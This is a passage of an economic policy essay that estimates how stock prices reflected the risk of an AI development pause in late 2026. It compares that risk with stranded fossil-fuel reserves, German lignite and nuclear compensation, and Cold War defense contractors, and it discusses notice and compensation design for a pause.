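News reports put the day's loss at between $2 trillion and $3 trillion because they counted different things. The $2.3 trillion is the fall in the value of the Nasdaq-100 by the close. The $3 trillion in Gioino's headline covers all American shares at a point during Thursday's trading. Nam (2026), in *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout*, put the loss in technology shares at $2 trillion. Nvidia alone lost $447 billion, according to 格隆汇. All of these are changes in paper wealth, and none isolates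 the part that came from fear of a pause.

Limits on data centers fit the pattern of losses best. Shares in power and equipment suppliers fell first, as they would if investors expected fewer new sites. The governor-elect of Texas, a major location for data centers, had promised to suspend data center approvals. Gioino notes that this would hurt operators such as CoreWeave before hurting the hyperscalers that are their main customers.

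Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could affect about 30% of the data center capacity due to be added in the United States in 2028, 格隆汇 reported. If, for illustration, half of Nvidia's profit came from American data centers and it permanently lost 30% of that half, the company would be worth 15% less. Under those assumptions, the pauses could explain all of Nvidia's roughly 12% fall over the two days only if investors expected most of the threatened capacity to be lost permanently, with few builders moving to other states.

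In a November 4 post, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda for the new Congress. Ansari was already a cosponsor of the House version of the Sanders bill, which no committee had approved, so the post revealed little new about her position. The election had made a hearing more likely, but President Trump could still veto the bill. The headline of 格隆汇's column attributes the crash to the proposed ban, but the column concludes that investors were actually afraid of slower construction.

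**Borrowing costs** had worried investors for weeks. The ten-year government bond yield had topped 5.30% in October, according to AP's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026), which made data centers more expensive to finance. But on November 5 the yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, which should have raised share prices slightly. Interest rates may therefore explain why AI shares were fragile, but not why they fell that day.

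Weak earnings in the chip industry would have caused some losses whoever won the election. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% on Thursday after disappointing results from technology companies. Critics had also been saying for months that AI shares were in a bubble, and some investors may have sold simply because others were selling.

On November 6, the S&P 500 rose 0.3% and Nvidia rose 2.8%. AP attributed several of the bigger gains to company news. For example, the data center company IREN rose 20% after reporting strong results and two new contracts. By November 11, the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all of the previous week's loss, according to Choe's *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was*.

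The ballot measures had still passed, and Democrats were still about to take over Congress. If the election had permanently lowered what AI companies were worth, prices should have stayed down. Investors may have decided they had exaggerated the threat, or much of the selling may have had other causes.

### From the second sell-off to December 4

The recovery ended almost at once. On November 20 the S&P 500 dropped 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, which left it more than 10% below its October record. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported a 14% fall in Nvidia's shares. The headline of Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026) refers to the French bank's description of that day's trading.

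Rennison (2026), in *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*, described worries that had built up over several weeks. Investors doubted that future profits would justify so much borrowing, supply shortages threatened some companies' growth, and Nvidia had a leadership crisis. Investors also worried about possible new hurdles for data centers, but that prospect had emerged more than two weeks earlier. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% on their second day of trading.

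On November 30, Anthropic became the first listed frontier lab to announce a delay for safety reasons. Amodei said the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

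This is weak evidence that investors don't mind restraint. At a discount rate of 10%, a six-week delay to all of a company's future profits would lower its value by about 1%, far too little to notice in a share that had lost 9% in a day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown, but a buyer who believed them would have had a good reason to pay more. Other AI shares also rose that day, though by less. In his essay, Amodei called for legal limits that would bind Anthropic's rivals as well, so even a price move caused only by the essay would reflect both the cost of a delay and the possible benefit of slower competition.

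Nvidia fell by more than 2% that morning but finished 1.4% higher, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that it gained another 2.7% on December 1, when it unveiled new models and Jensen Huang testified before Congress. On December 2 it lost over 3% after lawmakers said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. "The market is struggling to price the importance of congressional anger," a portfolio manager said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The lawmakers were angry about Nvidia's conduct, which had nothing to do with a pause.

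On December 4 the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297, below its close after the crash of November 5. Nvidia fell 7.8%, and the main news was its late filing. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that most shares outside technology rose, and linked the fall in AI shares to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify what companies spend on it. The sceptics had predicted a fall of this kind, and it happened without any new restriction.

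### Turning a price fall into odds

If analysts know what a pause would cost, they can work backwards from a fall in prices to a change in the odds:

fall in price = rise in the probability of a pause × loss if the pause happens + effect of all other news

McCluskey's median forecast is that a pause would cut the S&P 500 by 27.8%. If nothing else moved prices on November 5, the 4.4% fall implies that the chance of a pause rose by 4.4/27.8, or about 16 percentage points. This assumes that investors had previously put the chance close to zero. If they had already put it at 10%, the rise would be about 15 points, because prices would already have reflected part of the loss.

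The 16-point estimate is sensitive to its inputs. It rises to 23 points using the smallest loss in McCluskey's range, 18.9%, and falls to 12 using the largest, 35.9%. If other news caused half the fall in the index, the estimate is 8 points. The choice of dates also matters. Measured from the close on election day, the index was down only about 2.8% on November 5, which implies 10 points, and by November 11 the fall had almost disappeared.

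A 16-point rise is also politically hard to believe. Investors would have had to decide in one day that a strict two-year international pause was far more likely, while a president who opposed even much milder regulation still had a veto.

Repeating the calculation for different groups of shares is a way to test it. If prices had moved only because the odds of a pause changed, and the model's estimates of each group's losses were right, every row of this table would give about the same answer. The figures for the chip index, Microsoft and Alphabet come from 格隆汇.

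| November 5 | Fall that day | Immediate fall in McCluskey's model | Implied rise in the chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 4.4% | 27.8% | 16 points |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 12% | 56% | 21 points |
| Nvidia | 9.3% | 56% | 17 points |
| AMD | 17.3% | 56% | 31 points |
| Microsoft | 3.5% | 34% | 10 points |
| Alphabet | 2.0% | 34% | 6 points |

The estimates range from 6 to 31 points. Some of this spread is expected, because the model gives one average for each group and AMD may be more exposed than most chipmakers. But the rise implied by the chipmakers' share prices as a group is more than twice the rise implied by Microsoft's, so either other news also affected share prices or the model overstates how much hyperscalers would lose relative to chipmakers.

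Share price moves on September 14 suggest a problem with the model. Under the model, Nvidia's 3.3% fall would imply that the chance of a pause rose by about 6 percentage points, and the hyperscalers should have lost about 2%. Instead, three of the four rose that morning. Microsoft's 1.6% gain would imply that a pause had become almost 5 percentage points less likely.

The contradiction is only partial. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, which is much milder than the model's two-year pause, and a company might gain from a slowdown but lose from a pause. McCluskey's figures for the immediate falls also include a spell of panic selling, and the hyperscalers did fall in the November 5 crash. Still, hyperscalers account for $7.5 trillion of the model's $20 trillion loss. If they lost nothing in a pause, the index would fall by about 17% instead of 27.8%, and the November 5 crash would imply a 25-point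 rise in the odds.

For a given fall in share prices, the less damage investors expect from a pause, the more likely they must think it has become. The 4.4% fall could mean that investors think a pause has become slightly more likely and would be ruinous, or that they think it has become much more likely and would do fairly little damage. Share prices alone don't show which is true. A separate measure of the odds, such as a betting market on whether Congress will pass a pause, would help if people traded enough money on it.

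The formula counts any bad news about AI companies as news of a pause unless someone first removes the other causes. The S&P 500's 3.7% fall on November 20 would imply that a pause had become 13 points more likely, although that day's reports mention no new proposal for one. On December 4, OpenAI's disappointing revenue and Nvidia's late filing would add another 5 points.

### When export limits stranded Nvidia's H20 chips

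A US rule stranded physical goods in April 2025, when the government began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits, so it was left with stock it could no longer sell there. After trading closed on April 15, the company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

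The next day Nvidia's shares fell by about 7%, or roughly $190 billion. The S&P 500 also fell by about 2% amid fears over tariffs, so even this unusually clear announcement was not the only news affecting the price. Subtracting the market's fall still leaves a loss of around $130 billion, more than 20 times the expected charge. The chips already in stock therefore explain only a small part of the paper loss, which mainly reflected the future sales Nvidia stood to lose in China.

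In its results for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, less than it had expected, because it could reuse some of the materials. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Its revenue still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

Nvidia's share price recovered much faster than the value of its H20 inventory. The shares were back above their April 15 level by early May, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. In the quarter to July, it reversed only $180 million of the charge, after selling about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China. The US government agreed that summer to grant export licenses in return for a share of the revenue, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chips.

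Nvidia's shares could recover because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. A pause that covered every major lab would leave Nvidia with fewer other customers, especially if the pause also stopped data center construction. Nvidia might then be unable to sell the chips it had built for training clusters until the pause ended.

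## How far the carbon bubble argument applies to AI

Nvidia recovered from the H20 rule because it had other customers. Owners of coal, oil and gas would have few other buyers if governments everywhere limited emissions, and in 2011 the London think tank Carbon Tracker argued that share prices did not reflect this possibility. Its argument rests on a calculation that anyone can check, and no closely comparable calculation exists for AI.

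### Adding up the carbon

Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon*, written by James Leaton, starts from a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. The Potsdam Institute had calculated that emissions between 2000 and 2050 must stay below 886 billion tonnes to keep the chance of more than 2°C of warming to 20%. The world emitted 321 billion tonnes in the first decade, which left 565 billion. Burning all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 billion tonnes, nearly five times the remaining budget.

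The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies held reserves equivalent to 745 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If every owner in the world could burn only a fifth of its reserves, these 200 companies could burn 149 billion tonnes' worth, and up to 80% of their reserves would be stranded. Yet investors valued the companies, at a total of $7.42 trillion, as if they would sell all of their reserves. Carbon Tracker called the excess a carbon bubble.

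The 80% figure assumes an equal split, but the stranded share depends heavily on which producers get to sell. If listed companies used the entire budget and state-owned producers used none of it, the listed companies would strand 180 of their 745 billion tonnes, or 24%. Neither this split nor the equal one is likely.

A company can also lose 80% of its reserves without losing 80% of its value. Carbon Tracker pointed to Shell, which cut its stated reserves by about 20% in January 2004 and saw its shares fall 10% in a week. That suggests reserves account for roughly half of an oil company's value, so stranding 80% of them might cost shareholders 40%. Even 40% is probably too high, because some of Shell's fall must have reflected lost trust in its managers, and a barrel sold next year is worth more today than one sold in 2040.

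Timing causes a bigger problem for the argument. At 2011 rates, Shell had 11.5 years of proven reserves and BP about 13, while the world would take 16 years to use up the carbon budget. Both companies could have sold every proven barrel before the budget ran out. Investors may have overpriced the oil that would come afterwards, such as the 35 years of unproven reserves that BP hoped to develop. Listed oil and gas companies had budgeted $798 billion for capital spending in 2010.

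Those 16 years end in 2027. London's share and bond markets still attract companies seeking money for new fossil fuel reserves, according to Carbon Tracker's *A world first atmospheric and financial stress test for fossil fuel reserves*.

### Later estimates, and who would bear the loss

In 2015 Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins replaced the equal split with a model of which reserves would be cheapest to leave unused. *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming* uses a looser budget of about 1,100 billion tonnes for 2011 to 2050, which gives at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. Reserves still contained about three times that amount. PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations, reports their finding that a third of oil, half of gas and more than 80% of coal would have to stay in the ground until at least 2050. Widespread carbon capture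 from 2025 would change these shares very little.

The first of these estimates was in tonnes. *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) estimates a loss of $1 trillion to $4 trillion in present value, by comparing the fuel sales that investors expected with the sales in a simulation of the world economy. The top figure assumes that investors expect demand to follow the International Energy Agency's projections, that governments then enforce the 2°C limit, and that low-cost producers keep pumping as demand falls. In that case, owners would lose about $12 trillion by 2035, which is $4 trillion in present value at a 10% discount rate.

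If investors had instead already allowed for the spread of solar power and electric cars, the same policies would cost them about $3 trillion. Some of the stranding would therefore happen without new climate laws, much as the sceptics expect AI shares to fall without a pause. World GDP would change by less than 1%, because fuel-importing countries would gain most of what exporters lost.

More recent estimates are still in the trillions. Bloomberg Law's *Investors Risk $2.3 Trillion of Stranded Fossil Fuel Assets* (2025) reported one by the UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association, an industry body, and the research group Transition Risk Exeter. The $2.3 trillion covers infrastructure and investments as well as reserves, through the end of the 2030s.

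The owners of these assets often live far from the mines and wells. An oil field in Nigeria may belong to a company in London, whose shares may belong to a pension fund in Ohio, so private investors in rich countries carry more of the risk than the location of the oil fields would suggest. Britain had less than 0.2% of the world's fossil fuel reserves in 2011, but companies listed in London owned reserves equivalent to 18.7% of the remaining carbon budget.

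### Carney's case for early disclosure

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, brought the argument to central bankers and insurers in a September 2015 speech, *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015). He said that the carbon budget was between a fifth and a third of proven reserves, and that the industries most exposed to a change of policy accounted for around a third of the world's shares and bonds. He was more concerned about the speed of the loss than its size. If investors all changed their minds at once, a rush to sell could tighten credit for companies that had nothing to do with oil.

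Carney proposed that companies disclose the carbon intensity of their business and their plans for a 2°C world. Sceptics and believers could then invest according to their views, and prices would adjust as opinion shifted instead of collapsing in a "climate 'Minsky moment'", a sudden crash after a long period of complacency.

Suppose a climate law would cut a company's value from $100 billion to $50 billion. If investors go in one day from thinking the law impossible to thinking it certain, the company loses $50 billion that day. If they become convinced in five equal steps, a year apart, it loses about $10 billion at each step. The total loss is the same, but lenders and managers have time to react when it is spread over years.

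Disclosure mostly helps investors estimate the $50 billion. It helps them much less in judging whether the law will pass, which depends on the government. Carney likewise said that disclosure would bring the adjustment forward only if governments' policies were credible. By 2019 the supporters of the disclosure task force that followed his speech included three quarters of the world's most systemically important banks and eight of the ten largest asset managers, according to the Bank of England. But supporting a disclosure standard is easy, and doesn't show that investors were ready for a strict limit.

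### Whether investors noticed

Investors had their first clear chance to react on April 30, 2009, when *Nature* published research concluding that the world could burn less than half of its proven fossil fuel reserves by 2050 if warming was to stay below 2°C. In *Science and the stock market*, Griffin, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) ran an event study on 63 of the largest American oil and gas companies. Adjusted for movements in the market and the oil price, the shares fell by 1.5% to 2% over three days.

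Newspapers covered the research later. University of Otago researchers counted 88 stories in 59 print outlets, most of them in 2012 and 2013. Oil and gas shares barely moved in the three days around each story and slipped only slightly over the next two weeks. The researchers found no negative reaction among coal companies.

The 2% fall may have been small because American oil companies were less exposed than the average. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that unburnable carbon and lower fuel prices put 40% to 60% of large energy companies' market value at risk. If the possible loss was 50%, the method used for November 5 implies that a strict limit became four percentage points more likely. But under McGlade and Ekins's shares of unburnable reserves, only about 17% of ExxonMobil's proven oil reserves would be unburnable. If reserves make up half of the company's value, losing 17%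 of them would cost shareholders about 8.5%, and a 2% fall would be nearly a quarter of the entire loss.

The result is also fragile, because all 63 companies responded to the same news on the same days. That makes the sample closer to one observation than to 63 independent ones, and the effect is not statistically significant in the strictest test that accounts for this. Griffin and colleagues offer several reasons why investors might have stayed calm, including carbon capture and the difficulty of replacing oil in transport. They also searched the companies' latest annual reports and found no mention of unburnable carbon.

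Other studies look at valuations over many years. *Carbon Stock Devaluation* compares share prices with the accounting value of companies' assets. High-emission and low-emission companies had similar ratios before 2011. By 2018 the ratio was about 2 lower for high-emission companies, compared with a sample average of 4.1. The collapse in oil prices from 2014 may explain part of that gap, though a similar pattern remains after controlling for other company characteristics. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, found that American companies with higher emissions earned higher returns. That would make sense if investors saw a risk, paid less for the shares, and profited when no strict limit arrived.

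The most telling evidence comes from *Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves and Firm Value*, in which Atanasova and Schwartz found that oil producers lost value when they added undeveloped reserves, which take years of work and heavy spending to extract. The loss was larger when the reserves were in countries with strict climate policies. Investors seem to have penalized companies for adding the reserves that a carbon budget would threaten most.

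### The German owners who expected to be paid

Shareholders might also ignore a threat to their assets because they expect the government to compensate them. Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, tested this on a German plan to burn less lignite, a soft and very polluting coal. The plan changed twice in 2015, which let them compare shareholders' reactions to closure with and without compensation.

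In March the economy ministry proposed a levy on power plants more than 20 years old whose emissions exceeded a threshold. The researchers estimated that it would have cut profits by 18% at RWE, the most exposed listed company. After protests, the governing coalition chose in July to pay owners to move 2.7 gigawatts of lignite capacity out of the market and into reserve. Then a parliamentary research service warned that the payments might break European Union rules on state aid, and in September the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

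| News in 2015 | RWE, average five-day abnormal return | E.ON, average five-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Levy without compensation | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Closure with compensation | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Doubts about whether compensation was legal | −10.2% | −7.2% |

For each row, the researchers added up the abnormal returns over the five trading days around each announcement, then averaged the totals across the row's three or four announcements. Only the last row's average differs clearly from zero. The levy surprised electricity traders, since trading in German power futures jumped when the news broke, but shareholders hardly reacted. Sen and von Schickfus infer that shareholders had expected compensation all along and sold only when it came into doubt. They cautiously estimate the later fall at more than 20% over five days, or around 2 billion euros for RWE.

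The cost of dismantling nuclear plants is another explanation for much of that fall. In the same week in September, the press reported on a government study which found that power companies had set aside too little money for this. E.ON, which had 28% of its capacity in nuclear plants and 8% in old lignite plants, lost 22% that week. RWE, which had 15% in nuclear plants and 31% in old lignite plants, lost 15%. The losses therefore match nuclear exposure better than lignite exposure.

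Sen and von Schickfus tried to rule this out by comparing both companies with EnBW, which owned nuclear plants but no lignite plant that the levy would affect. EnBW's shares did not fall unusually. But public bodies own almost all of its shares and few are ever traded, so the share price is a poor guide to what investors thought. The study makes it plausible that shareholders count on compensation, but it doesn't establish how much they would lose without it.

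### What Germany paid

They were right to count on it. The government proposed to pay 1.61 billion euros for the 2015 reserve, or about 600 million euros per gigawatt. Sen and von Schickfus calculated that RWE would be very slightly better off than if it had kept its plants running.

In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 and promised lignite companies 4.35 billion euros in compensation, including 2.6 billion for RWE. The European Commission questioned whether this was more than necessary, since rising carbon prices might have closed some of the plants anyway, but it approved RWE's share in December 2023. By then RWE had agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years early, without asking for more money.

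Nuclear plant owners in Germany received less than they had hoped for. In 2010 the government extended the lives of their plants by an average of 12 years, then reversed the decision in 2011 after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the state could take back the extra years without paying for them, but that it owed the companies compensation for investments they had made in reliance on the extension and for some older production rights they could no longer use. In 2021 the government settled with four companies for about 2.43 billion euros.

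The court distinguished money already spent from profits that owners only expected. By the same reasoning, a government that paused AI might owe something for data centers but nothing for growth value. An American court would apply different law and might not make the same distinction.

### Reasons to build more and hurry

Compensation can increase the number of assets that a government eventually has to strand. Suppose a company can build a data center for $10 billion. It will be worth $12 billion if no pause happens and $4 billion if one does, and the chance of a pause is 30%. The expected value is

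0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6

in billions of dollars, so the company should not build. If it expects the government to cover the $8 billion loss, the data center is worth $12 billion either way, and the company builds. It gains $2 billion, taxpayers take on an expected cost of $2.4 billion, and the country is $400 million worse off.

Sen and von Schickfus call expected compensation almost a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies that expect a rescue build and borrow more, and the government then has to rescue them to avoid a wider crash. They recommend that governments say early and credibly whether they will pay. A cut-off date would also help, because a company can't claim surprise at a rule the government announced before construction began.

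Announcing a limit in advance can speed up the activity it is meant to reduce. Suppose an oil owner can earn $40 on a barrel today or $60 in five years. At a discount rate of 5%, the later sale is worth $47 now, so the owner waits. If the owner then learns of an even chance of a ban within five years, the later sale is worth only $23.50, so the owner sells today and the emissions come sooner. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox.

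In Mercure and colleagues' worst case, low-cost producers behave in a related way. They keep up production as demand falls, which lowers the price and drives higher-cost rivals out of business. American and Canadian producers suffer most, and their governments can't protect them by refusing to adopt climate policies, because the price depends on demand in the rest of the world.

### AI has no budget to count against

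Oil companies and AI companies both owe much of their value to cash that investors expect many years from now. Carbon Tracker cites an analysis by McKinsey and the Carbon Trust in which cash from year 11 onwards makes up more than half of an oil and gas company's value. Anthropic's value depends even more on the future, since growth value made up about nine tenths of it at the offer price. In either industry, a government could forbid much of the activity that investors have paid for.

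Carbon Tracker could show the conflict with arithmetic because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much AI development is safe. Lawmakers could limit the computing power a lab may use to train a model, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as better algorithms made it possible to train more capable models with the same computing power. Labs also don't list future models in their accounts the way oil companies list reserves.

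An analyst could add up the revenue needed to justify every AI company's share price and compare the total with what customers might plausibly spend. This would be a useful test of whether all the companies can succeed at once, but that question has nothing to do with a pause.

Even for fossil fuels, the arithmetic shows only that companies can't sell all their reserves *if* governments enforce the limit. An investor who bought oil shares in 2011 because governments seemed likely to miss the target was making a political forecast that has so far held up fairly well. Saying that AI shares contain the same kind of bubble means saying that investors underestimate the chance of a pause. AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget to support that claim, and share prices don't reveal how likely investors think a pause is.

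A country that refused to join in would also face different incentives. If the rest of the world stopped buying oil, a country that kept drilling would see its fields lose value. But if the rest of the world stopped training new AI models, a lab in a country that carried on could gain value by winning customers everywhere with a better product, unless other governments kept it out of their markets or cut off its supply of chips.

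### Chips age, reserves keep

A pause would damage the value of chips and oil fields differently. If a government stops production at an oil field for two years, the owner can sell the same oil afterwards, but chips age even when nobody uses them. The table assumes a 10% discount rate and, for chips, a five-year working life with equal income each year.

| Asset | Loss from a two-year stop | Loss from a permanent stop |
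|---|---|---|
| Oil field | 17% | 100% |
| Training chips that sit idle | 46% | 100% |
| Training chips that switch to inference and earn half as much | 23% | 50% |

Idle chips lose far more value than the oil field in a temporary stop. If the chips can earn half their usual income in another use, which is an invented figure, they lose only a little more than the field in a temporary stop and much less in a permanent one.

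Because chips have short working lives, a government could also avoid stranding them by giving notice. If it announced today that training would stop in five years, chips bought this year would have finished their working lives by then. A coal power plant with 40 years of steady income ahead of it would lose 61% of its value if it had to close with the same notice. Carney's advice to start early and follow a predictable path would therefore protect AI equipment better than power plants. It would do little to protect growth value, which would fall as soon as investors believed the announcement.

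### A pause that can end, and models that keep earning

Most stranded-asset estimates assume that climate limits last. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models a permanent climate mandate and finds that it gradually strands fossil assets by making reserves in the ground worth less to their owners. The closest equivalent in AI is the permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders bill. Under a temporary pause, AI assets would keep some of their value because owners would still have some chance of resuming.

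*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models a rising carbon price that eventually drives fossil fuel production to zero. The idle assets keep some value because the carbon price might change again. Geoengineering, which means cooling the planet directly, could lower it. When carbon dioxide reaches 600 parts per million, the model's carbon price is about $121 a tonne without geoengineering and $33 with it. Fossil fuel companies can therefore gain value as deployment approaches, before it has any effect on the climate.

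A reliable way to make advanced AI safe could likewise raise the value of a paused lab's shares, by giving governments a reason to let the lab resume. In the model, however, if geoengineering might suddenly fail, then beyond a certain level of carbon dioxide fossil fuel companies are worth less than if nobody had tried it. Similarly, if governments trusted a safety method that later failed, the labs might face harsher rules than before.

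Labs could also keep selling their existing models during a training pause, so it would be more like a ban on exploring for oil than a ban on burning coal, which would leave coal companies with nothing to sell. Under an exploration ban, oil companies could keep selling from the wells they had already drilled, and those with large reserves might even gain because nobody could bring new supply to market. Labs would have a further advantage because models, unlike wells, don't run out. The ban would most hurt companies whose share price depended on oil they had yet to find, and Anthropic's valuation similarly depends on models it has yet to train.

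### How to give notice without starting a rush

A form of the green paradox could affect AI. Oil owners who expect restrictions hurry to sell because they can choose whether to sell a barrel now or later. Unused computing time can't be saved for later, so chip owners already have good reason to keep their chips busy. A lab that expects a pause could still hurry by moving chips from inference to training. If it normally splits them evenly between the two, it could double its training until the pause began, though it would have to turn customers away. The pause would then start with more dangerous models already built.

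Long notice is therefore a bad idea if the law only sets a date on which training must stop. Lawmakers could instead limit how capable a model may be, and apply the limit to models that labs had already trained. A lab would then gain nothing by rushing past the limit. McCluskey's scenario comes close to this, since the pause begins in 2028 but holds development at about the level of the best models of 2026. The weakness of this approach is that a regulator would have to test for dangerous abilities, and labs would dispute the results.

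Disclosure would be useful here too. If labs published how they split their computing power between training and inference, investors could estimate what a pause would cost, and regulators could see a rush beginning. The estimated saving from a training pause at Anthropic varies threefold depending on that split. Labs could also publish which of their contracts for computing power they could cancel, and at what price.

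Compensation is harder to get right. A government could offer to pay for chips and buildings bought before a published date, but not for anything bought later. That would protect lenders and remove the reward for building more. It would not satisfy the shareholders of a company like Anthropic, because most of their potential loss would be in the value of expected growth, which the offer would not cover.

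## What private investors stood to lose from nuclear arms control

Private investors own most of what an AI pause would strand. The US government owned its nuclear weapons, the plutonium in them and the plants that made them, so arms control threatened much less paper wealth. But listed companies built the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carried the bombs, and their shares fell when the Cold War ended.

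### Government plants, private managers

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Congress passed within a year of Hiroshima, made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough of either for a weapon in a reasonable time. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons, or make an atomic weapon without the commission's permission. The Act also made it a crime to help produce bomb material in another country, so contractors could not threaten to move abroad, as an AI lab might.

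Private companies could still mine uranium, and the commission could guarantee them a price. But on public land where the government had reserved the uranium, it paid miners for finding and extracting the ore, plus a fair profit, and not for the ore's value in the ground. A miner there could not build up reserves to sell at a high price. Congress later loosened the rules on ownership, and the U.S. Code (2010) lists exceptions to them for licensed plants and for the United States Enrichment Corporation's plants.

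The government hired companies and universities to run facilities it owned. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces this arrangement to Los Alamos, where the government owned the buildings and equipment and the University of California supplied the staff. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories still work this way.

The chemical company DuPont built the $350 million Hanford plutonium plant during the Second World War for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, DuPont was still stung by accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, and vowed to leave the bomb business after the war. In 1950 it reluctantly agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb, for another one-dollar fee. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government would again pay all the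 costs and receive all the patents.

AT&T, the telephone company, took even less. In May 1949 President Truman asked it to run the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico, which assembled bombs and made parts for them. Necah Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, recounts that AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, insisted on taking no profit or fee. He also wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, and he asked for a statement explaining the decision to stockholders.

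Some people suspected that AT&T also took on Sandia to improve its position against the Justice Department, which was suing to separate it from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The case ended in 1956, when AT&T accepted strict regulation but kept Western Electric. If running Sandia helped, shareholders did profit from nuclear weapons, but not through future bomb sales that an investor could have valued.

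Other contractors earned ordinary fees. Suppose a plant costs the government $1 billion a year to run and the contractor earns 3% of that, or $30 million a year, with five years left on its contract. At a discount rate of 10%, those fees are worth $114 million today. If the contractor were certain to keep the job forever, they would be worth $300 million. A treaty that closed the plant would therefore cost the contractor's shareholders at most $300 million. The government, as the plant's owner, would bear any loss on the buildings.

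### Companies with orders to fill

Makers of missiles and bombers had more to lose because they sold a product and owned factories. But they depended on a single customer that wanted a limited number of weapons.

Suppose the Air Force buys 200 missiles a year for five years to build a force of 1,000, then 50 a year to replace the oldest ones. The manufacturer makes a profit of $1 million on each missile. At a discount rate of 10%, profits from the first five years are worth $758 million and all later profits $310 million, so the company is worth about $1.07 billion, or 5.3 times its current yearly profit. A treaty that banned the missile would wipe out that value, and shareholders would have good reason to object. But relative to current profit, they would lose far less than Anthropic's owners, because Anthropic's offer price was about 203 times its yearly profit.

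Steady orders also make profits easier to predict. Cortes, Vossmeyer and Weidenmier (2022), in *Stock Volatility and the War Puzzle*, found that American share prices are 25% less volatile during wars and other conflicts. They suggest this is because stable defense spending makes companies' future cash flows easier to forecast.

The existing business of General Dynamics, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy, can still largely justify its share price. In early 2026 the company reported a backlog of $130.8 billion, about two and a half years' sales. In June its market value was $93.2 billion, roughly 15 times its yearly free cash flow, according to Trefis' *General Dynamics (GD)* (2026). At a 10% discount rate, a company whose cash flow grows by 4% a year forever is worth about 17 times this year's cash flow. At that rate, none of General Dynamics' market value was growth value.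 At 12%, about 14% of it was. These figures cover the whole company, which also makes tanks and business jets, so investors' stake in its nuclear work is smaller.

Investors valued General Dynamics even more cautiously after the Cold War. Shortform's *General Dynamics History* puts the company's 1991 market value at about $1 billion, on sales of about $10 billion.

| Company | Market value, billions of dollars | Yearly sales, billions of dollars | Market value per dollar of sales |
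|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, 1991 | 1 | 10 | $0.10 |
| General Dynamics, June 2026 | 93 | 53 | $1.76 |
| Anthropic at its offer price, November 2026 | 1,500 | 67 | $22 |

### Defense shares and the threat of peace

A rival's build-up could persuade the government to order more missiles than it had planned, so investors in weapons makers sometimes paid for expected growth. *Growth opportunities and corporate debt policy* (Goyal, Lehn and Racic, 2002) compared 61 defense companies with 61 other manufacturers between 1980 and 1995. Relative to the other manufacturers, the defense companies' growth opportunities rose substantially during President Reagan's build-up in the early 1980s and shrank when the Cold War ended. *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market* (Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu, 2026) covered a longer period and found that military contracts increased manufacturing employment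 and raised the market value of the companies that received them.

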